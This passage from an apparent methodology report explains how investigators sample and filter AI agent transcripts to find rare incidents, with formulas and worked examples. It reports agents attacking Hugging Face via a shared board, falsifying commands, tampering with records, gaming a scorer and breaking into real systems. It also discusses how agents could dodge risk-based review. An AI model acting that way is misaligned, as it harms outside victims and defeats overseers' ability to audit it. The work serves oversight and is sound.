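Agents that read the board without posting don't appear as authors. The rule for the final set should have picked them up, because its search term would normally appear in their transcripts too, but tracing authors can't confirm that it did. The rule and the test both start from the board, so both would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and agreement between them isn't evidence that no such agent was missed.

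OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through its software store. METR scanned transcripts for other channels, and the results suggest that only a small minority of the relevant communication took place elsewhere, for example on outside services. However, OpenAI had chosen most of these transcripts because they mentioned the board, so the scans are more likely to reveal a second channel used by the same agents than a separate group of agents.

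A better test would use the victim's own records. Investigators could draw a random sample of hostile requests from Hugging Face's logs and try to trace each one to an agent, as METR did with messages. That would measure how much of the attack the transcripts covered, whether or not the agents had talked to each other. It would still give the most weight to the attackers that sent the most requests.

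Anthropic's incidents had no shared message board, but network logs could serve the same purpose. The company has acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. If complete logs survive, investigators could trace a sample of outgoing connections back to runs to test whether the searches had covered every run with internet access. Victims' reports would have been a poor substitute, since the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the break-ins.

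### Missing and altered records

A transcript may not include the whole run. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the container (the isolated software environment where the agent worked) had reverted to an earlier state. Such a reset erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but left the agent's messages on the board. Two of the 100 messages in METR's final test came from one agent whose container had been reset. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it saw messages from itself that it didn't remember sending.

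Some transcripts also seemed to stop too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after the likely author's transcript ended, although an automatic process sent the last one and the agent may already have finished. METR estimated by a separate method that resets had erased about 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board. It therefore gives separate figures for the agents in its set, which accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and for the records, which captured only a little over 90% of it.

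Gaps of this size probably matter little for counting the agents that joined an attack lasting many hours, because an agent that took part is likely to have left evidence elsewhere in its transcript. They matter more for explaining why one agent acted as it did, since the decisive moment may be missing. The gaps also may not be random. METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that some resets happened because agents tampered with the systems around them. If so, more of the record is missing for the periods when agents behaved worst.

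Investigators can sometimes reconstruct missing details. METR estimated the times of individual actions from points where an agent happened to see the time, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to occur in clusters, so most of the tests came from stretches where the estimates were bound to be accurate. In sparser stretches and near the ends of transcripts, estimates could be off by hours, and by about nine in the worst case. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a further check, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

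Altered records are harder to deal with, because the transcript itself may mislead the reader. METR found falsified commands in 96 transcripts, but that count is a minimum, since its sweep missed several cases the team knew about. The cases it found were small and obvious experiments. A more skilful alteration would be designed to be harder to detect, and searching the transcripts alone cannot rule one out.

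METR's argument against large-scale falsification is indirect. An alteration that leaves no trace is far more advanced than crude experiments, so if agents had managed one, some of their intermediate attempts should have been visible. METR saw no such attempts. It also saw no messages announcing a success, although it did not search thoroughly for them. Many agents also wanted to remove earlier parts of their transcripts, but METR found no case in which one succeeded. The argument is persuasive for the week it covers, when the agents openly discussed and shared their methods, but it would be much weaker for an agent working alone.

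Investigators can also compare what an agent posted on the message board with what its transcript shows. This comparison depends on an accurate copy of the board, and OpenAI made its copy on 20 July. OpenAI has said that by 19 July its agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran the software store, which would have made it fairly easy for them to edit or delete messages. In the transcripts up to 13 July, METR found attempts to do so but no successes, and it thinks significant changes are unlikely. It had no transcripts from the following days, when the agents had the best opportunity. An earlier copy, stored where the agents could not reach it, would have removed most of this doubt.

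## How large a random sample must be

Once investigators have the right records, they can calculate how much a random sample is likely to reveal before drawing it. The mathematics is the same for transcripts as for invoices or crates of fruit. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard for finding pests in plant shipments, has formulas and tables that investigators can use directly.

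In their simplest form, the formulas assume that a reader who opens a bad run always recognises it. This is optimistic, since PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for sampling in company audits, warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement.

### The chance of seeing at least one case

Suppose that a share p of the runs in a large population is bad. A run drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n runs drawn independently are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the sample contains at least one bad run, so

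chance of at least one bad run = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The sample size n needed for a 95% chance is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The Hugging Face investigation gives two realistic values of p. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its set had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% had falsified commands. A reviewer would need to draw 14 runs at random for a 95% chance of seeing the first behaviour, and 42 for the second.

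| Share of runs that are bad | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 7% | 42 | 64 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For rare behaviours, the required sample size is inversely proportional to prevalence, so a behaviour a tenth as common needs about ten times as many runs. Raising the chance of including the behaviour at least once from 95% to 99% takes roughly half as many runs again. Even the smallest of these samples, 14 runs, would take one person 3,500 hours to read if each transcript took 250 hours, as a run of several million tokens might.

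### What an empty sample rules out

Investigators often have to do the calculation in reverse. They have read n runs and found nothing, and they want to know how common the behaviour could still be. The usual answer is the prevalence at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. People can also estimate the limit in their heads. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs the bound is 3%, and after 300 it is 1%. The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples, giving 30% after ten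 clean runs when the exact figure is 26%.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use the rule when a side effect has not appeared in their trials. The companies can also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of one sex, but n is then the number of patients in the subgroup. The same applies to transcripts. About a tenth of the runs in OpenAI's second selection for METR came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a random sample of 100 would include about ten Sol runs. If all 100 were clean, the bound would be 3% for the whole set but 26% for Sol.

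A bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Finding nothing in 300 runs is consistent with a prevalence of zero or of just under 1%. One percent of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would be about 1,400 runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, the researchers looked for it. A report of a clean sample should therefore state how many runs the reviewers read and what they were looking for.

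### Six bad runs among 141,006

The first formula treats each draw as if the reader put the run back and might pick it again. In practice, nobody reads the same run twice, and each harmless run ruled out makes the next one slightly more likely to be bad. The IPPC says inspectors can ignore this effect if the sample is less than 5% of the population. The effect matters too much to ignore when readers are looking for a handful of bad runs in a very large collection.

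Take the six runs in which Claude broke into real systems. If reviewers read a random fraction f of the population, each bad run has a chance of 1 − f of being in the part they leave unread. The chance that all six are there is very nearly (1 − f)⁶. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.393,

so the reviewers would have to read about 39% of the runs, or some 55,400, for a 95% chance of hitting any of the six. The simpler formula would have put the number at about 70,400. Even at ten minutes a run, 55,400 runs would take one person more than 9,000 hours, or about five working years.

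| Runs read | Share of the population | Chance of including any of the six | Chance of including one particular run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 7,050 | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| 14,100 | 10% | 47% | 10% |
| 55,400 | 39% | 95% | 39% |
| 133,956 | 95% | almost 100% | 95% |

An incident confined to a single run is the hardest to find, because the chance of finding it equals the share of runs read. A 95% chance requires reading 95% of the runs, however many there are. In the IPPC's tables, an inspector looking for one infested item among 1,000 likewise has to examine 950.

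This seems to conflict with standard advice. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the US Government Accountability Office, calls it an "intuitive but incorrect belief" that a sample must be a fixed percentage of the population. The advice is right when prevalence is what matters. About 300 runs are enough to detect a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, whether there are 100,000 runs or ten million, because the number of bad runs grows in proportion to the population. Sampling a fixed percentage takes more runs than necessary from a large population and too few from a small one. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) calculates that if a tenth of the items in a shipment are infested, inspecting 2% of the shipment has a 19% chance of detecting the infestation when there are 100 items and a 99.8% chance when there are 3,000.

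With serious incidents, however, people usually want to know whether there has been even one. Even a large population may contain only a few bad runs, so the chance of finding them depends on the fraction read. A company that reads 300 random runs from every evaluation becomes less likely to find a single break-in as its evaluations grow.

### When runs are related

The six runs made up only three incidents. Four of the runs were attempts at the same exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Anthropic says that in each, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target, discovered the real company on the internet, and attacked that instead. The other two incidents each took place in a single run.

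Reviewers who read a random 39% of the population would have had an 86% chance of finding the four-run incident but only a 39% chance of finding each of the two single-run incidents. Their chance of finding all three would have been about 13%. To raise it to 95%, they would have had to read 97.5% of the runs. Anthropic considers the four-run incident the most serious, but an incident that occurs only once may still do a lot of damage. In one of the single-run incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

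Related runs cause a different problem when reviewers select them in groups. Suppose a model attempts 100 exercises ten times each, and 20 of the 1,000 runs are bad. A random sample of 100 individual runs has an 88% chance of including at least one bad run, however the bad runs are spread across the exercises. Reviewers may prefer to choose ten exercises at random and read all ten attempts at each, so that they have only ten set-ups to understand. If all the bad runs come from two exercises, this reduces the chance to 19%, because the reviewers make only ten independent choices even though they still read 100 runs.

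Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size, the number of unrelated runs that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and r measures how alike the runs in a group are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With groups of ten and r at 0.3, 100 runs give about as much information as 27 drawn individually. If none of them is bad, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of bad runs of roughly 11% instead of 3%. Reviewers seldom know r in advance, and the IPPC makes a similar point about inspectors, who seldom know how clustered pests are. The simplest remedy is to draw runs individually, even if reviewers then have to learn more set-ups.

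Sampling runs individually gives a fair picture of the runs on record, but it doesn't make those runs independent evidence of what agents will do next time. As evidence of how agents would behave elsewhere, the 1,300 transcripts are closer to one observation than to 1,300. For example, agents developed the technique behind the falsified commands together and posted it on the message board, and a number of others then tried it. The 7% measures how far that technique had spread on one board by 13 July. It might be close to zero in an evaluation where agents couldn't communicate, and much higher in one where they had another week.

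### What to count

The sample size also depends on what investigators count. The Hugging Face attack was a single incident, but it accounts for a very different share of the agents than of the messages. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, the shares would be as follows.

| What investigators sample | Share connected with the attack | Number needed for a 95% chance of seeing the attack |
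|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | about 700 of 1,200, or 58% | 4 |
| Messages on the board | 15 of a random 100, or 15% | 19 |
| All agents, if there were 20,000 | about 700, or 3.5% | 85 |

The 19 messages would take a few minutes to read, though a reader might not understand them without the transcripts behind them. The first row is less useful than it looks, because investigators could draw agents from the board only after discovering it. The third row is the best case for someone who did not yet know that anything was wrong.

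The right unit to sample depends on the question. Investigators would naturally sample agents to learn how many took part, and incidents to learn how often a company's systems harm outsiders. They can also sample one unit to learn about another, as survey researchers do when they choose households at random and interview the people in them. GAO notes that each person must then belong to only one household. Investigators sampling transcripts therefore need to decide beforehand how to treat sub-agents and runs that restart after a crash.

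### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs takes many more runs than seeing it once. Suppose investigators read 14 runs and find three bad ones. Their best estimate of the prevalence is 21%, but the 95% interval is 5% to 51%.

In a large random sample, the estimated share varies around the true one with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For a margin of E on either side, the sample must therefore be

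n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E².

With a prevalence of 20% and a margin of five percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, to about 984. The required sample is largest when the prevalence is 50%, at 385 runs for a five-point margin, so investigators who have no estimate of the prevalence can use that figure.

Population size has little effect on the sample required. For small populations, GAO divides the sample size n by 1 + n/N, where N is the number of runs in the population. This reduces the sample from 246 runs to 207 for METR's set of about 1,300 transcripts, but leaves it at 246 for Anthropic's 141,006.

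The formula requires an initial guess at the share being estimated. GAO suggests getting one from a preliminary random sample of at least 30, which can then form part of the final sample. METR sampled 30 agents to see how far one coordinating agent's influence had reached, and found that nine had received assignments that led back to it. That is 30%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 49%. Estimating the share to within five points would have taken about 229 more transcripts, but 30 seems enough for METR's purpose, which was only to show that the coordinator mattered.

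A five-point margin is useless for rare behaviours. If one run in 1,000 is bad, even a rough estimate of between 0.05% and 0.15% requires reading about 15,400 runs, and investigators would expect about 15 of those to be bad. When the whole population contains only six bad runs, reading a sample to estimate the rate makes little sense.

Investigators should also allow for records they can't use. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, guidance for researchers who study harm to patients, cites a Swedish study that expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions. The researchers wanted a margin of error of one percentage point, for which the formula gives 1,825 admissions. They chose 2,000 because they expected a tenth of the records to be missing or incomplete. Extra records don't correct the bias that missing ones can cause.

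A larger sample also doesn't help if the definition is wrong. GAO compares this to weighing people on a scale that is off by a pound, which gives the wrong average no matter how many people are weighed. METR's figure of 20% for interest in tampering came from a classifier that seems to have used a narrow definition. Earlier estimates, with looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. That 30-point difference is six times the five-point margin of error that a sample of 246 runs would give.

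### How long a recurring fault goes unseen

Companies that review runs routinely face a slightly different question, which is how long a fault will continue before someone notices. Suppose a badly configured test produces one bad run a week, and reviewers read a random 5% of each week's runs. Let D be the average number of weeks until they read a bad one. One week passes in any case. There is then a 95% chance that they have missed the bad run and are back where they started, so

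D = 1 + 0.95 × D,

which gives D = 20 weeks. In general, the average wait is one divided by the chance of success in each period. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* uses the same rule to show that a hospital would have a result with a yearly probability of 0.00057 about once in 1,754 years.

If one run a week is bad and reviewers read a random 5% of all runs, they will take 20 weeks on average to reach a bad one, after missing 19 others. Half the time the wait is 14 weeks or less, but about one time in twenty it is more than 58. Reading 10% of the runs would halve the average to ten weeks. Reviewers catch more frequent faults sooner, and with five bad runs a week the average wait at 5% is between four and five weeks.

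For the same amount of reading, the company could instead review every run from one week in 20. It would then be certain to find a fault that recurs every week, after ten or eleven weeks on average and 20 at most. But it would have to do all the reading at once, and could miss a fault that started and stopped between reviews. A fixed schedule is also predictable. GAO warns that an employee who works out how auditors choose files can arrange the files so that the evidence of fraud is never selected, and random selection prevents this.

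The earliest incident that Anthropic found in July dated from April, so it went unnoticed for roughly three months. If the company had been reading a random 5% of these runs all along, it would have had about a 26% chance of reading at least one of the six bad ones. For an incident that occurred in only one run, the chance would have been 5%, however long the sampling continued.

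## Sampling the riskier records more heavily

Simple random sampling gives every run the same chance of being read, even when reviewers have good reason to think some are riskier. A run that had internet access or ended in a string of errors is more likely to contain problems than one that finished an easy exercise in four steps. Reviewers can read more of the riskier runs and still estimate how common a behaviour is across all runs, provided they know each run's chance of being sampled. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important categories, such as conversations about mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's traffic.

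### Drawing from groups

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the runs into groups, or strata, using something they know about every run before reading it, such as the model, the task or a risk score. They then decide how many runs to read from each group and draw that number from it at random.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) did this with 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks. After removing poor-quality records, the study grouped the runs by model, task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). It dropped groups with fewer than 10 runs and drew at most 30 from each of the others, so it could take every run from a group of 30 but only 1% of a group of 3,000. The cap kept the largest groups from dominating a study of how agents typically behave. Investigators looking for a rare incident should keep the small groups, since a set-up run only five times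 may be one that nobody checked.

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs and a risk score puts 500 of them in a high-risk group. Reviewers read all 500, plus a random 5% of the other 9,500. They find 20 cases in the high-risk group and 2 in the random sample.

| Group | Runs | Runs read | Cases found | Each case counts as | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 500 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
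| Others | 9,500 | 475 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 975 | 22 | | 60 |

Dividing the 22 cases by the 975 runs read gives 2.3%, which is much too high because the high-risk runs make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the population. The correction is to divide the cases found in each group by the share of the group that the reviewers read:

estimated cases = 20 ÷ 1 + 2 ÷ 0.05 = 60, or 0.6% of all runs.

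Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A case with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 cases when it is selected, so on average it counts once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the estimate is right on average however reviewers group the runs and divide their reading among the groups, as long as they read at least one run from each. A bad risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

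Two-thirds of the estimate comes from two cases. If the reviewers had found one, they would have estimated 40 cases in total, and if they had found three, 80. The 95% interval for the number of cases among the 9,500 lower-risk runs is about 6 to 140. The 20 high-risk cases add no sampling error because the reviewers read every run in that group, so the interval for the total is about 26 to 160, or 0.3% to 1.6% of all runs.

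If there are really 40 lower-risk cases, the sample will contain none of them about 13% of the time. The reviewers would then estimate 20 cases in total and might believe that the risk score had caught everything, although finding none in a sample of that size is compatible with almost 60 lower-risk cases.

### How to divide the reading

The reviewers in this example spent more than half their reading time on 5% of the runs, which works well for finding cases but poorly for counting them. For counting, the best way to divide reading time among the groups depends on each group's size, how much its runs vary, and how long they take to read. Let N be the number of runs in a group, n the number that reviewers read, c the time needed to read one, and σ the standard deviation of the results. When each result is yes or no, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prevalence in the group.

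Each group adds about N²σ²/n to the variance of the estimated total. Reading one more run from the group therefore reduces the variance by about N²σ²/n², at a cost of c. If an extra hour would reduce it more in one group than in another, the reviewers should move the hour there. They have the best division when the gain per hour is the same everywhere, which happens when

n is proportional to N × σ ÷ √c.

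If every run takes the same effort to read, this is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. A group whose runs are nearly all harmless or nearly all bad needs less reading for its size, because a small sample represents the rest well.

In the example, N × σ is about 98 for the high-risk group and 615 for the others, so the rule assigns 134 of the 975 readings to the high-risk group and 841 to the rest. The table compares this with two other ways to use the same 975 readings, assuming the high-risk group truly has 20 cases and the rest have 40. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true total of 60.

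| Plan | High-risk runs read | Other runs read | Cases found, on average | Standard error, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 49 | about 926 | 6 | 24 |
| Neyman allocation | 134 | 841 | 9 | 22 |
| All high-risk runs and 5% of the rest | 500 | 475 | 22 | 28 |

Reading every high-risk run finds nearly four times as many cases as simple random sampling but gives a slightly worse estimate of the total. Neyman allocation gives the best estimate, but only by a small margin. Reviewers who mainly want to catch incidents should accept the slightly worse estimate and read every high-risk run.

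The time a run takes to read affects the best sample sizes less than one might expect, because they depend on the square root of that time. If a high-risk run took 40 minutes to read and any other run took ten, reviewers with the same total time would do best to read 83 high-risk runs and 1,044 others.

The rule also requires reviewers to know how much each group varies before they have read it. Liu and colleagues had to guess this when estimating how well a model answered exam questions. They had a smaller, cheaper model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and used that variation as a stand-in for σ. They also added a constant so that groups where the smaller model gave the same answer every time would still be sampled. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same precision. But exam questions with definite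 answers are an easier test than transcripts, and Liu and colleagues say that extending the method to open-ended work remains difficult.

### Giving each run its own chance

Reviewers don't have to use groups. They can give each run its own chance of selection, perhaps 50% for the highest risk score and 2% for the lowest. A bad run of the first kind then counts as 2 and one of the second kind as 50. If y is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a harmless one, and π is the run's chance of selection, then

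estimated prevalence = (sum of y ÷ π over the runs read) ÷ number of runs in the population.

Every run must have a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. If reviewers exclude all runs below a certain score, they can't learn what those runs contain by weighting the others.

A very small chance of selection can also give one run too much influence on the estimate. A bad run with a 0.1% chance would add 1,000 cases if selected. Liu and colleagues found that older methods, which weight each item separately, did no better than simple random sampling on their benchmarks. The small model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger model, so those questions had a low chance of selection and a very large weight when selected. A minimum chance of 2% would limit each run's weight to 50.

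Adaptive sampling goes a step further by changing the chances as the review proceeds. Reviewers read a first batch, revise the risk scores in light of what they found, draw the next batch using the new scores, and continue until the budget runs out. They have to record each run's chance at the moment they drew it, because the plain average of a sample drawn this way is biased, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *ProEval* (2026) gives a correction for runs drawn one at a time without repeats. If reviewers draw M runs from a population of N, the result from the m-th run gets the weight

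1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1),

where q is the chance that the run had of being picked on that draw. The estimate is the average of the weighted results. If every remaining run was equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. If the run was twice as likely as average and the sample is a small part of the population, the weight is about a half.

Investigators often follow leads less formally, for example by reading every attempt at an exercise after finding one bad attempt. They should report any cases they find this way, but leave them out of the weighted estimate unless the random draw also selected them.

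### Correcting a cheap reader

Reviewers can also have an inexpensive AI model judge every run and use careful readings of a smaller number of runs to correct the result. They average the model's verdicts across all runs, then add the average difference between the careful verdicts and the model's, weighting each difference by the inverse of that run's chance of getting a careful reading.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often to use the expensive reader. Its share of the readings should fall with the square root of its price, so a reader that costs four times as much should normally read half as often. It should also read more often where the cheap reader is likely to be wrong. In one test comparing two chatbots, this approach reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. That result used settings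 from similar earlier comparisons, and the improvement was smaller when the researchers learned the settings from the first 200 examples.

The cheap reader is less useful for estimating the prevalence of rare behaviours. At a fixed sampling rate, it helps only if its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the true answers, p(1 − p), which is small when the prevalence p is low. The scanner in the opening example made 34 mistakes in 1,000 runs, an average squared error of 0.034, while the variance at a prevalence of 1% is only 0.0099. Reviewers who only want to estimate prevalence would do better to ignore its output and rely on careful reading. If they instead give each flagged run a 20% chance of being bad and each unflagged run a 0.2% chance, the error falls to 0.0084 and the scanner becomes slightly useful.

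*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines easily obtained predictions with adaptive sampling and warns that predictions alone usually give a biased estimate. More careful readings would not remove the bias if reviewers used them only to improve the predictions.

The savings from weighted sampling vary widely. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), where people judged descriptions of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to, it needed about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling. The researchers could measure how strongly each neuron responded to an input, which gave them a strong hint about which inputs were worth rating. Reviewers of agent transcripts rarely have such a good hint about which ones to read.

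### What cheap signals find

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) of the cloud company DigitalOcean tested whether simple behavioural signals can pick out the agent transcripts most worth reading. They used public records from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail customers played by a language model. Their software looked for signals such as a customer rephrasing a request or asking for a human, near-identical replies, failed tool calls, and repeated calls with the same inputs. It also looked for satisfied customers, since developers can learn from successes. It detected all of these signals with fixed rules, without running a model.

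The researchers selected 100 runs at random, 100 with at least ten customer messages, and 100 using a score that combined the signals. They shuffled all 300, and three experts labelled each run by majority vote without knowing how it had been chosen. A run was "informative" if it contained enough concrete evidence for a developer to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

| How the runs were chosen | Informative | 95% interval | Informative among failed runs | Informative among successful runs |
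|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 44–64% | 76% | 41% |
| Ten or more customer messages | 74% | 64–82% | 84% | 50% |
| Behavioural signals | 82% | 73–89% | 96% | 67% |

Signals clearly beat random selection, and not just by finding more failures. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the mix of failed and successful runs, the signals still scored 78% against 54% for random selection. Their eight-point advantage over choosing long conversations is less certain, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 23% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The experts also disagreed about what counted as informative. One judged 57% of the runs informative and another 74%. The paper does not give the size of the pool, so it is hard to know how selective the signals were.

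Of the randomly chosen runs, 54% counted as "informative", so the label doesn't mean a run was rare. It doesn't mean a run was dangerous either, since the experts mostly cited problems with tools or conversation and had no category for serious harm. At that rate, even a perfect method could do only 1.85 times as well as chance, and the signals did about 1.5 times as well. A useful risk score for rare incidents has to beat chance by much more. In the example of 10,000 runs, cases were about ten times as common in the high-risk group as elsewhere, but most of the estimated cases were still outside that group.

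Some of these signals might have helped flag real incidents. In the four runs where Claude attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, it first had trouble reaching the target, which could have triggered the signal for failed calls. But failed calls are common in hacking exercises, so many harmless runs would have triggered it too. An agent that broke into the wrong system without difficulty might have triggered no signals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals miss runs that look fluent and unremarkable but are factually wrong, and they recommend using other checks too.

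The documentation for Plano, software that uses the same signals, describes them as filters that "exclude the uninformative middle". Excluding those runs altogether is reasonable for developers improving a product, but investigators who did so would give the runs a zero chance of selection and learn nothing about them.

### Estimating behaviour that is missing from the records

Researchers can also produce new examples of a rare behaviour instead of searching for existing ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then generated answers from the altered versions. They weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it, so an answer that the altered version was 100 times as likely to write as the original would count as a hundredth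 of a case. The method matched the results of brute-force testing with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Brute-force testing had already shown why so many samples matter. When the researchers took one model's single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

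Other researchers start from the prompts that users might send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict what will happen at deployment scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulations are less informative for rarer events, and proposes a way to search for extreme cases and estimate how common they are.

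These methods estimate what a model is likely to do, but reviewers have to establish what it did in a particular set of runs. The estimates can help reviewers decide which runs to treat as high risk, though a single estimate may not hold for a slightly different task. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

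### Keeping an unpredictable random share

The main objection to sampling by risk is that the scores reflect failures people already know about. Anthropic's first review covered only runs that it believed could have reached the internet, and it missed one that could have. If reviewers read only high-scoring runs and use the results to update the score, the score will get better at finding familiar problems, but the reviewers won't learn about other problems in the runs they skip.

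The US Internal Revenue Service runs two kinds of audit. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), it chooses most audits by risk to recover unpaid tax, but also selects about 15,000 returns a year in a stratified random sample. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, find new kinds of non-compliance, and train the model that scores risk. It doesn't use the risk-based audits to train that model.

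Henderson and colleagues tested whether one sample of tax returns could be used both to recover underpaid tax and to estimate underpayment across all returns. When they always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and used a model to estimate the rest, the estimates were substantially biased. Adding even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it. A method that gave riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection was unbiased and recovered similar amounts of money, though its estimates varied more.

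AI agents may also behave differently when they expect someone to review their work. The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Agents can also pick up clues by accident. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in one safety benchmark revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark". An agent that worked out which actions raised its risk score could avoid them, and its worst runs would then fall into the group that reviewers read least.

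Reviewers can address both problems well by reserving a share of their reading for runs drawn at random from the whole population, including those with the lowest scores. They draw these runs after all the runs have finished, using random numbers the agents never had access to, so an agent can't tell which runs they will read. In the example, the 475 lower-risk runs serve as this share. At that sampling rate, if an agent misbehaved in 20 low-scoring runs, reviewers would have about a 64% chance of reading at least one of them.

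A random draw doesn't stop agents from behaving better in every run of an evaluation than they would in real use, so reviewers would also need to draw from records of real use. It also doesn't help with altered or missing transcripts.

The share reserved for random review is easy to cut because most of the records in it will be dull. Critics of random tax audits complain that they burden honest taxpayers, and the number of these audits has been falling. Reading a harmless transcript takes only the reviewer's time, but a team facing a deadline will be tempted to spend that time on runs that look riskier. If the reviewers in the example cut the random share from 5% to 1%, their chance of seeing at least one of the 40 cases outside the high-risk group would fall from 87% to 33%.

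## Filtering everything cheaply and measuring what is missed

A random sample leaves most records unread, so it is a poor way to find a handful of bad runs among millions. Investigators can instead run a cheap test on every record and have a stronger, more expensive model read only those it flags. Computer scientists call this a cascade. The cheap test may be a search for text patterns or a small AI model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the software that Dubois and colleagues use in their worked example, supports both.

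A good first-stage filter looks for traces that a bad run almost always leaves in the record. The keyword search in the guide by Dubois and colleagues missed refusals because a model can word a refusal in many different ways. The first stage of Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, which are easier to find. An agent can rarely reach an outside machine without an address appearing in the record, unless a script hides the address or part of the record is missing.

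A small model usually gives each record a score, and someone has to choose the cut-offs. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes a general design with a lower and an upper cut-off, in which a stronger model reads the uncertain records between them. Investigators of serious incidents would want the stronger model to read the highest-scoring records too, because they can't accuse an agent of a break-in based only on a small model's score. They therefore need only the lower cut-off. Lowering it reduces misses but can greatly increase the stronger model's workload. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a filter with a threshold of 0.15. Passing on scores within 0.05 of the threshold covers only borderline records, but a margin of 0.15 passes on everything from 0 to 0.30, and those records then account for most of the running time.

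### What the search costs and what it finds

Let N be the number of records, c₁ the cost of the cheap test, F the number of records it flags, and c₂ the cost of a careful reading. Then

total cost = N × c₁ + F × c₂.

If the filter flags a share f of the records, the cascade is cheaper than reading everything carefully when c₁ is less than (1 − f) × c₂.

At illustrative prices of a thousandth of a cent per transcript for a text search and ten cents for a reading by a strong model, searching Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost about $4,800, and reading the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged would cost $920,000. Having the strong model read all 481 million would cost $48 million. Nearly all of the two-stage total comes from the second stage, so a better filter may be worth paying for. A filter that cost 50 times as much would pay for itself if it flagged about 26% fewer transcripts.

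The search finds a bad run only if both stages catch it. If the first stage flags a share r₁ of the bad runs, and the second recognises a share r₂ of those, then

overall recall = r₁ × r₂.

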